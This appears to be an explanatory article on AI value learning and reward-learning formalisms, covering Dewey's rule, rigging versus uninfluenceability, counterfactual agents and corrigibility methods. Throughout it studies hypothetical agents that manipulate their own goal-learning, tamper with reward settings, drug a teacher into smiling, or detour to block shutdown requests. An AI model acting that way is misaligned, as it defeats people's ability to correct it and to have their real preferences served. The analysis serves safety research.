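# Goals Defined by Facts About the World: Telling Value Learning from Manipulation

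## What does it mean for a goal to be defined by facts about the world?

Computer programs usually pursue objectives that their programmers wrote out in full, such as winning at chess or finding the shortest route. Researchers in AI safety have proposed giving more capable systems a goal that refers to some fact outside the system, such as what a particular person prefers. The system then has to find out what that fact is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the idea with an example. Someone writes down a description of a set of values and seals it in an envelope. They then build an agent about as intelligent as a human and give it a single goal: "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope."

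The agent does not know at first what is on the paper, but it can guess from what it knows about people and what they write. The note is more likely to be about reducing injustice than about covering the world's lakes with shopping bags. The agent acts on its best guesses and has good reason to learn more, because almost any values are easier to realise once it knows what they are. It also has reason to avoid irreversible steps early on. If it wiped out humanity and then learned that the note was about human welfare, it could not undo the damage. Learning changes the agent's beliefs about what its goal requires, but not the goal itself.

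Value learning, in the strict sense, combines a fixed final goal that refers to some fact with changing beliefs about what the goal demands. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake; opening the envelope is only a means. Some authors use the term more broadly. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) treats "value learning" and "value loading" as names for one process, which can be modeled either as a series of separate agents or as an agent that updates a probability distribution over values, and only the second model fits the envelope example.

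A system's goal has to refer to what people want, even though a clever enough system would probably work that out anyway. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why by comparison with evolution. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. A machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions perfectly and have no motive to carry them out.

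### The basic vocabulary

A goal's target is the fact it refers to, and its pointer is the part of its definition that picks out the target. In Bostrom's example, the target is a set of values and the pointer is the phrase "described in the envelope". A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that is unsure of its target has many candidate utility functions and a probability for each. The probabilities it starts with are its prior, and its probabilities after considering the evidence are its posterior.

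*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the example of a fridge to explain how evidence should work. Seeing milk in the fridge should change a person's opinion about whether there is milk in it, but merely deciding to look should not. A person who holds a picture of milk in front of their own eyes while looking will also "see" milk, but will learn nothing about what is in the fridge. Wireheading, the general form of this trick, means getting a high score by interfering with the thing that produces the score.

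An agent causally influences something if acting differently would have changed how that thing turned out. The agent with the picture of milk influences what it sees but not the milk itself.

### Dewey's value-learning agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned the idea into a rule for choosing actions. The agent takes each available action in turn and considers every history that might follow, a history being the complete record of its actions and observations up to some end point. For each history it works out how probable each candidate utility function would be, given that history as evidence. It multiplies each candidate's score for the history by that probability and adds up the results. Finally it weights each history by how likely the action is to bring it about. With *a* for the action, *h* for a history and *U* for a candidate utility function, the value of an action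 is

V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

where Σ means "add up over all of these". The agent takes the action with the highest value.

The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* applies Dewey's rule to a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking the customer subtracts 0.1. If the drone scored every plan with its current 50/50 mixture of utility functions, delivering to either place would score 0.5 and asking first would score 0.4, so it would never ask. Under Dewey's rule, the drone instead scores each history with the probabilities that would hold at its end. If the customer answers "home", all the weight goes to the utility function that rewards home delivery, so asking and then delivering there scores 0.9. The same is true for "work", so the drone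 asks first.

According to the same post, computing the inner sum for every history gives the agent one ordinary utility function over histories, fixed from the start. The whole design therefore depends on P(U | h), the rule that connects what the agent observes with what it should value. A mistake in this rule is a mistake in the goal itself, and the agent has no higher standard by which to correct it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, doubted that anyone could specify this rule correctly and asked why the pool of candidates should contain an adequate one. No real computer could run the calculation as written, because there are far too many possible histories.

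Bostrom restates the rule using possible worlds instead of histories, which makes the pointer easier to see. For each possible world, the agent works out which utility function would meet a stated criterion in that world. In the envelope case, the criterion is "described in the envelope", and the envelope contains different letters in different possible worlds.

A goal can depend on a fact that has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald. If the agent could instead choose a pie worth 9 in either case, it would have a reason to study political history before choosing. Such uncertainty matters only while some conceivable observation could reduce it. Suppose the value of cake depended instead on the result of a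 coin that someone tossed inside a sealed box and then blew up. P(U | h), the probability of utility function U given history h, would be the same for every history, and the agent would behave as if it had a single utility function, the average of the two.

### Reinforcement learners and value learners

A reinforcement learner tries to maximize its reward, a number that a person or a program sends it. A value learner can learn from the same feedback, so the two are easy to confuse. *Superintelligence 21* separates them by imagining an owner who keeps calling some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would aim to hear the word, and would gain by tricking the owner into using it more often. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of something hidden, so it would gain nothing from a trick that made the evidence less reliable. It might even do things it didn't expect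 the owner to call friendly, if the values it had inferred supported them. Whether that is welcome depends on how good the inference is.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give the causal reasoning behind this contrast in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises the agent's reward. The owner's word directly raises the reinforcement learner's reward, but it affects the value learner's score only through what the agent does next. When every path from a signal to the final score runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the signal is to make it more informative.

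Some readers of the post were not persuaded. One argued that saying "friendly" causes something to become a positive example, so an agent could validly learn from the training data to force the supervisor to say it, or to steal the reward button. Another replied that the word makes something a training example, but not an instance of what the agent cares about.

The algebra in Everitt and Hutter partly supports the sceptic. They define an agent that infers a utility function from its reward signal and takes the signal at face value. When it receives reward *r* in state *s*, it rules out every candidate utility function that does not assign *r* to *s*. Its estimate of the state's worth therefore equals the reward it observed, whatever produced that reward. This value learner ranks its actions exactly as a reinforcement learner would, and if it can make its chess sensors report a win, it has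 no reason to play chess. The reply to the sceptic holds only for an agent that considers how its evidence was produced when interpreting it.

### Three ways to steer the goal

Suppose the makers of a household assistant give it the goal of ordering the dinner that "the account holder" wants. Anna holds the account, so the assistant's goal is to order the dinner she wants, which is soup. Her brother Tom wants pizza, and he can get it in any of three ways.

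Tom can forge evidence by typing on Anna's phone that she would love a pizza. Anna still wants soup, and the goal still refers to her, but the assistant now has a false belief about what she wants. In the envelope story, the equivalent is showing the agent a faked photograph of the letter.

Tom can change what Anna wants. He talks about pizza all afternoon until she wants one too, so the assistant is right about her when it orders pizza. An agent whose goal depends on the letter can similarly change its target by rewriting the letter. More careful versions of the goal therefore fix the date at which the letter counts, or refer to what the letter would have contained if the agent had acted otherwise.

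Tom can instead make the pointer pick out something else by putting the account in his own name. Anna still wants soup, and the assistant may know that, but its goal no longer depends on what she wants.

Pizza arrives in all three cases, so the outcome does not show which method was used. The methods require different defences, however. An assistant that weighed evidence more carefully might notice that the message fits badly with Anna's habits. The same care would not help against Tom's afternoon of talk, because everything the assistant believes about Anna by the evening is true.

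Evidence about what someone wants can also mislead when nobody is manipulating it. Anna may order soup every week only because she has never tried the curry she would like better. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring preferences from behaviour, assumes that the person acts approximately optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and studies an observer who tries to infer what a person wants while that person is still learning how to get it. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

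Everitt and colleagues draw a related distinction for reinforcement learners between tampering with the information that reaches a reward function, which resembles forging evidence, and tampering with the reward function itself or with the feedback that trains it. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which gives it a reward function that always returns the maximum. They also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". Which kind of tampering that would be depends on how the goal is defined. The extra likes are misleading evidence if the goal is to show useful content, but the algorithm has changed the target if the goal is to show whatever users happen to enjoy.

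### Who might do the steering

The assistant could do everything that Tom did. An AI that only predicts Anna's dinners gains by being right about her, but an AI that has to satisfy her may also gain if she becomes easier to satisfy. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes a test: if the AI had a magic button that rewrites human brains, would pressing it have positive expected utility for the AI? If so, the design has a problem, even if the AI's only task is to flag pictures of the number nine. In *The Pointers Problem*, a follow-up to John Wentworth's post of the same name, Abram Demski calls this incentive the hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem is that of an AI seizing its own reward signal.

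The principal, the person or group whose preferences the system serves, can also steer. If the assistant served the whole household, Anna would have a reason to exaggerate her dislike of pizza, and the others would have a reason to exaggerate their own preferences. Soares worries about a case with far more at stake, in which a few operators control a superintelligent system. He calls this "a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions".

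Outsiders include a pizzeria with an advertising budget, a thief who has Anna's phone, and Tom, once the account is Anna's alone. They only need to know what the assistant treats as evidence, or whose wishes it follows, and don't need access to its code.

The strangest candidate is an agent that the AI only reasons about. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) discusses a fallback plan in which an AI on Earth would do what it believes superintelligent AIs elsewhere would tell it to do, if someone asked them. Although the AIs never communicate, a distant AI that foresaw the arrangement could create many copies of itself to give its wishes more weight. In a simpler variant, the AI on Earth would look for signs of "beacons" that alien AIs had actually built, which might lead those AIs to spend enormous resources on building them. Bostrom suggests a filter that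 would count only AIs that came into existence independently.

### Three families of proposals

Indirect normativity defines an AI's goal as whatever a specified, idealised process of reflection would endorse. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

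An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, a human and a robot take turns acting to achieve the human's objective. The part unknown to the AI can be any information that encodes the task, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a set of tests that a piece of code should pass.

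Pointer-based proposals give a system a small amount of information that picks out human values and leave it to learn the rest. Demski calls this information a compressed pointer. Wentworth, in the original *The Pointers Problem*, places the conceptual difficulty in the pointers rather than in the values.

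## When does a change in an agent's goal count as learning?

Indirect normativity, assistance games and pointer-based proposals all let an agent revise its view of what its goal requires while acting on that goal. They therefore need a test that separates revisions the agent has learned from those it has arranged. The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* shows the difficulty with an example. A tossed coin is lying on a rock, and an agent's reward function depends on which side is up. At first the agent gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. It becomes certain of the answer if it looks at the coin, but also if it turns the coin to heads itself. In both cases the agent has a prior and updates it on evidence, so that can't be the definition of learning. However, an agent that only looks doesn't know beforehand which answer it will get.

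### Cake or death

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong turned that difference into an equation, starting from an example based on an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths and gives each a probability of 1/2. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which value is right before it acts. It follows Dewey's rule, so it scores each history using the probabilities it holds at the end of that history. It has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would answer "cake".

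If the agent asks, all the probability goes to cake, it bakes one, and the history scores 1. If it doesn't ask, the probabilities stay at 1/2 each, and three deaths score 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking and causes the deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer. Dewey's rule made the delivery drone willing to ask questions, but the drone did not know what its customer would say.

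The trouble is that the agent can predict which way its values would move and yet hasn't moved them. Ordinary beliefs leave no room for this. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and is about to read a forecast. The forecast may raise or lower their estimate, but if they already knew that it would raise it to 80%, they should believe 80% now. The average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the present probability. Armstrong asks the same of values. For every candidate utility function *u* and every available action *a*,

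E[ P(u is correct | a) ] = P(u is correct)

where E means the average over everything the agent might observe after the action. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". Asking can still move the probability of cake from 1/2 to 0 or to 1, as long as the agent thinks both moves equally likely. Everitt and Hutter later adopted a closely related condition, which is what lies behind their remark that deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's opinion about the milk.

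Armstrong also found a way around the equation. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and only one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It will find out before it acts. Its plan is to make whatever turns out to be easy, for an expected score of 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. Now a reliable informant offers to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". After hearing that, the agent would make one of the hard thing and score 1, so it prefers not to listen. Yet the expected probability of cake is 1/2 whether it listens or not, and the same goes for death. The agent satisfies the equation while avoiding the truth. Armstrong's answer is to require the equation to hold given any fact *h*:

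E[ P(u is correct | h, a) ] = P(u is correct | h)

Given that cake is easy, listening lowers the probability of cake from 1/2 to 0, which the stricter equation forbids. Armstrong did not know how to design such an agent in general, and suspected that the equation might be too strong to be useful.

### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) restated the problem for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. The agent interacts with the world for a fixed number of steps, and a complete history *h* records every action and observation. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process is any rule that gives each reward function a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. This definition is loose enough to include a rule under which the agent writes down a reward function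 of its own choosing and then obeys it.

Weighting the reward functions by their probabilities gives the expected reward function after a history:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R

If an agent is evenly split between a function that pays for banking and one that pays for medicine, e(h) pays half of what each of them would. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in any history, the average

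Σ_h P(h | history so far, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy. If the choice of policy can change it, the process is riggable. An agent with an unriggable process can learn a lot about its reward function or very little, but it can't push the expected result in a direction it likes.

Uninfluenceability is a stricter requirement about where the answer comes from. Let μ stand for an environment, meaning a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ), which links environments to reward functions, generates it in this way:

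P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward function, or at least the probability of each possible reward function. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, expresses the same idea without algebra, saying that the result of the learning depends only on an outside fact the agent cannot control.

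In a causal diagram of a general learning process, one arrow runs from the agent's policy to the history and another from the history to the reward function, so the agent's choices can affect the reward function. In an uninfluenceable process, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment, and no path leads to it from the policy, so the history serves only as evidence about the reward function.

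Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. When the agent averages its later beliefs P(μ | h) over all the histories a policy might produce, the result is its current belief P(μ), as with the weather forecast. The expected reward function therefore averages out to Σ_μ P(μ) × Σ_R P(R | μ) × R, which does not depend on the policy.

### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues apply these definitions to a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent and treat the answer as final. The function R_B rewards banking and R_D rewards medicine. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so the child gets 10 if the parent says "banker" and 1 if the parent says "doctor". Whether asking a parent counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

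Suppose first that the child knows the parents agree and thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. The process is then uninfluenceable, because a fact about the world already determines the answer, and asking either parent reveals it.

Now suppose that the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely. Each parent will say "banker" with probability 1/2, so the expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever one the child asks. The process is unriggable, but the child can still influence it. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose that the world alone fixed the correct reward function. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of R_B, and it might be in this world, so R_B must be correct there. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of R_D, so R_D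 must be correct there too. They can't both be correct, so the world alone doesn't fix the reward function, and in this world it depends on which parent the child asks.

Finally, suppose the child is sure that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is then certain to lead to R_B, and asking the father to R_D. The process is riggable because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

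The rule "ask a parent and obey" is the same throughout, so the wording of a rule doesn't show whether it is riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a more surprising case, in which an AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one truthful and one a liar. One rule is to find out carefully which guard is truthful and, once sure, ask that guard. Another is to ask a guard at random straight away and take the answer as true. The careful rule is riggable, because an AI that expects an unwelcome answer can put off becoming sure, or spend the time getting control of the truthful guard. The careless rule counts as genuine learning, because the answer "cake" rules out half of the possibilities. Either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is a liar and people prefer death. The AI may well end up serving the wrong preference. Passing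 the test means that the AI has learned from something beyond its control, which need not be what its makers had in mind.

### Why an unriggable agent still asks questions

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Under an unriggable process, the expected reward function is a martingale. Whatever action *a* the agent takes next, averaging over the observations *o* that might follow gives

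Σ_o P(o | h, a) × e(h, a, o) = e(h)

The proof is short. Since the average of the final reward function doesn't depend on the policy, e(h) has a definite value partway through a history, however the agent acts afterwards. Taking one more action and averaging over its possible results computes the same average in two steps.

The expected reward function stays level, but the amount of reward the agent expects to collect can rise. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (2026) states this generally, noting that the expected utility of a fixed action is a martingale as evidence arrives, while the expected utility of the best available action rises or stays level on average. In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, a robot plays the child on a small grid. If it gives each career a probability of 1/2 and goes straight for the banker's prize, it expects a reward of 4.9. If it asks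 a parent first, it loses some time but can then go for the right prize, and it expects 5.2, so it has a reason to ask even when it can't bias the answer.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated in a strange way. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

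The probability that the agent will want white to win is 1/2 whether or not it makes the swap. Without the swap, it wants this if the coin lands heads, and with the swap, if the coin lands tails. The average is the same, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent always gets its reward by losing, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent will always make the swap.

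Armstrong's stricter equation from 2015 would have excluded this swap. Given that the coin will land heads, the swap changes the probability of the "white wins" function from 1 to 0. More generally, if the fact *h* is a complete description of the environment, the stricter equation requires the environment alone to fix the probabilities, which is very nearly the definition of an uninfluenceable process.

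*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes a simpler way for agents to exploit the same loophole. If the real learning process is slow or incomplete, an agent may randomise its own preferences to settle them sooner. Suppose a person is equally likely to answer "tidy" or "cook". An agent that tosses a coin instead of asking, and obeys the result, leaves the average unchanged but learns nothing about what the person wants.

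### How close are the two conditions?

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function, e(h), after every history h. The same policies are optimal for both because an agent's expected reward depends on the learning process only through e(h).

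The counterparts can be very odd. For the child who considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, one of them works as follows. If both parents would say "banker", the correct reward function is 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D. If both would say "doctor", it is 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B, and if they would disagree, it is an even mixture of R_B and R_D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is equally likely to be in the world where both say it and the world where only she does, and the average of the two functions is

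1/2 × (3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + 1/2 × (1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

so the child behaves just as before. Formally, the child is now learning a fact about the world. But nobody who told a child to ask a parent meant that the parents' agreement on banking should make success in medicine count as a loss.

The chess process is unriggable, so by the same theorem it has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and an agent that used the counterpart would still lose its games on purpose. Making a process uninfluenceable is therefore not enough, and a designer also has to check whether the rule P(R | μ) describes the fact that the agent was supposed to learn.

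A follow-up post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, gives a version of the same example in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but a single fact, the ghost's opinion, now determines both. The post uses the ghost to explain why processes that are unriggable but not uninfluenceable tend to break down. They depend on the coincidence that "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. If the child finds the mother's diary, the two will probably stop being equally likely, and it will then matter which parent the child asks. The ghost's diary would change what the child expects to hear from both parents equally, so the process would stay unriggable.

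### Giving up reward under every reward function

Suppose the child is sure that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking the father is then better whichever function is correct, because it gives 10 instead of 9 under R_B and 1 instead of 0 under R_D. But the child asks the mother, because it then ends up with R_B and collects 9, whereas asking the father would leave it with R_D and a reward of 1.

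Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty: on every reward function that the process might select, the worst result of some other policy is better than the best result of the one the agent follows. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward under an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. To relabel a process is to keep its structure, so that the same histories lead to the same labels, while changing what each label rewards. (The relabelling has to respect mixtures, so that an even blend of two old functions becomes an even blend of the two new ones.)

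The theorem doesn't predict that a given riggable agent will harm itself. The reward functions in the proof are artificial, and a real agent's candidate reward functions may never give it a reason to do so. But a designer who relies on this is depending on the details of those candidates, and when an agent has to learn its reward function, the assumption is that its designer could not write that function down.

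### The gridworld experiment

The robot in the experiment moves on a grid four squares wide and three high. The father stands one square west of the robot's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north of the starting point and a stethoscope directly south. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The robot learns its "correct" career from the first parent whose square it enters, and if it asks neither, it stays evenly split between R_B and R_D.

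Armstrong and colleagues compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, for which the correct reward function is the one the mother would state. They also scored both agents against the mother's answer. They trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to, and ran every set-up 1,000 times.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
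|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on which career is unknown | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent walks north at once. The standard agent also knows what she would say, but its learning process counts the money in full only after she has said it, so the agent spends five turns on the trip instead of one. Going straight north would have been better under both reward functions, so this is an example of the sacrifice theorem that involves no relabelling.

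When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them, because asking either would leave it with R_D, which gives little reward. If it asks nobody, half of its reward function still rewards money, and it expects 1/2 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Yet it knows that both parents would endorse R_D, and by that standard it has gained no reward and wasted a turn.

The case in which all four combinations are equally likely is unriggable, and the standard agent goes wrong there because the father is closer. Going to him and then to the right prize takes three turns, while going by way of the mother takes five. In the half of cases where the parents agree, the standard agent actually earns 5.2 on average. In the other half it fetches the wrong thing and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. That shortfall depends on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as the authority.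 If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have been right every time. The loss in the "doctor" case doesn't depend on that choice, because the parents agree. The experiment demonstrates the theory in a world with a dozen squares and doesn't show how often trained systems behave like this.

### Three envelopes

The counterfactual agent is one example of a repair that works on any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain the repair with three instructions about an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change the past. If it has to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write in one that is easy to maximise. If it has to maximise the reward function that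 would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

To apply the repair, the designer picks a default policy, written π₀. For each environment, the agent considers what would have happened under the default policy and which reward function the original process would have selected at the end of it:

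P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so nothing the agent does can change the answer. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk east to the mother.

The default policy matters a great deal. If the experimenters had used a default that walks into a wall without asking anyone, the original process would have left the two careers evenly split in every environment. The repaired agent would then have gone for the money in all of them, regardless of what any parent would have answered. A default policy has to do enough to reveal what people want, but not so much that it influences their answers.

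### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues develop the counterfactual idea alongside another uninfluenceable design, which they call direct learning. Their test case is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, but the user wants only diamonds there. The agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but the agent receives the correct one if it visits the user's square. Two other squares hold the reward settings for rocks and diamonds, and the agent flips a setting between −1 and +1 by standing on its square. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

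A direct-learning agent is a value learner whose target is the user's intended reward function, so it has no reward function in the grid to tamper with. Assistance games rely on this design. If the agent knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. It would not update on corrections from another source in the grid that it knew to be untrustworthy.

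The counterfactual agent optimises the reward function it would have had under a fixed safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Once it has seen how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, and it pursues diamonds without waiting for the correction.

*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* translates between this model and Armstrong and colleagues' model. Everitt and colleagues divide the agent's observations into data, which give it information about the reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. Their diagrams show the user's intended reward function separately, but from the agent's point of view it is part of the environment.

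Everitt and colleagues argue that value learners gain from influencing a signal only by making it more informative. This applies to both designs, but it rests on assumptions that may fail outside a grid. For a direct learner, the user's data must affect the world only through the agent's own actions, must reveal nothing about how the rest of the world works, and must not be a direct input to the reward. If a user's reaction to a question also revealed where the diamonds were, for example, the agent might provoke reactions to find them. Even when the assumptions hold, seeking better information can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

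A direct learner needs a likelihood function, a rule that gives the probability of each thing the user might do, given each thing the user might want. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward function and so can't learn the rule from experience. Designers usually assume, as in inverse reinforcement learning, that people act approximately optimally. Data that the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption, and an agent with the wrong likelihood function may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent avoids this problem because it can observe how its reward function changes, but it has to assume that people would have responded in the imagined world as they do in the real one.

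### What the repair requires

The condition "if nobody had turned you on" is hard to define for an agent that knows it is running. One approach is to build a random event into the system. *Motivated Value Selection* describes a hypothetical shutdown signal that travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of being blocked. The agent's utility function can then refer to the case in which the signal is blocked. Paul Christiano, in a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), warned that reasoning from extremely improbable events can produce strange beliefs. An agent that supposes a one-in-a-trillion event has occurred may find it more likely that something is wrong with its whole picture of the world.

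The instruction also has to refer to the right things. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process of "asking a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", and leave that problem open. If asking a parent is defined as certain sounds coming from a certain place, a counterfactual agent will faithfully learn which sounds would have come from there.

The most awkward drawback of preventing an agent from influencing its learning process is that this limits people's ability to correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certain to be riggable, since the agent can affect whether and how they modify it. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if people would not have made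 it under the safe policy. This could happen often, because people tend to correct a system for something it did, and they would never have made such a correction if the system had stayed switched off.

Other designs start from the need for correction and give up the requirement that the agent's actions never affect its final reward function. *Motivated Value Selection* itself ends with one. When people change the agent's utility function from *u* to *v*, the agent receives the new function together with two constants:

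new utility = v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

The constants cancel any gain or loss the agent expects from a change in its goal, so it has no reason to resist or cause the change. But the agent also gives no weight to what it will value later, and would sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in what it values now.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) seeks a similar result by a different method. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Hudson's example is an agent on its way to a target that may receive a shutdown request, and that could detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Since the agent can already refuse without penalty, the detour only wastes time, and the bonus means that going straight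 to the target and accepting the request scores highest. The agent also considers only the reward for its current action, so it has no reason to influence what its goal will be later. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, although it would not stop the agent from blocking updates if doing so lost it no reward. Neither this method nor Armstrong's compensation gives the agent a reason to find out what people want, and both leave that to whoever can send the update.

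A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objected that uninfluenceability doesn't prevent the manipulation that people worry about most. Suppose a reward function counts how often the agent's teacher smiles, and the learning process gives it probability 1 whatever happens. The agent can't influence which reward function it has, so the process passes every test above. But the agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The tests check only whether the agent can influence which reward function it ends up with, not what it does to people to score well on that function. This matters most when the reward function refers to people's preferences and those preferences can change.

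The tests also cover only the agent's own influence, because the formalism treats everyone else as part of the environment. If Tom bribes the mother to say "banker", the process "do what the mother says" is as uninfluenceable as before, and the agent following it will correctly learn what Tom paid her to say. Researchers already study such attacks in reinforcement learning. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives the conditions under which an outsider who alters the reward signals can make a learner adopt a policy the outsider has chosen.

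## How far can forged evidence move such a goal?

How far an outsider such as Tom can steer an agent by forging evidence depends on how the agent interprets that evidence. If an agent's goal refers to someone's preferences, each message, rating or choice it receives is testimony, a report about a fact the agent can't inspect from a source that may be mistaken or fake. Bayes' rule determines how much such a report should change the agent's beliefs.

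### One message, then three

An agent has two candidate goals, A and B, and considers them equally likely. An honest message names the right goal 95% of the time. With probability *f*, however, an attacker controls the channel and always sends "A". The chances of receiving an "A" are then

P("A" | A is right) = (1 − f) × 0.95 + f

P("A" | B is right) = (1 − f) × 0.05 + f

Because A and B started out equally likely, the odds for A after one such message are the first number divided by the second. If f is 0, the odds are 19 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95. If f is 0.1, they are 0.955 to 0.145, a probability of about 0.87. If f is 0.5, the probability is only 0.65.

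Three "A" messages ought to be much stronger evidence than one. An agent that treats them as honest and independent multiplies the odds together and gets 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1. But suppose it allows a probability of 0.1 that a single attacker controls all three. The odds are then

(0.9 × 0.95³ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1) ≈ 8.7

or 8.7 to 1. Three honest mistakes in a row would be a one-in-8,000 event, so almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the attacker, and further messages through the same channel do nothing to remove it.

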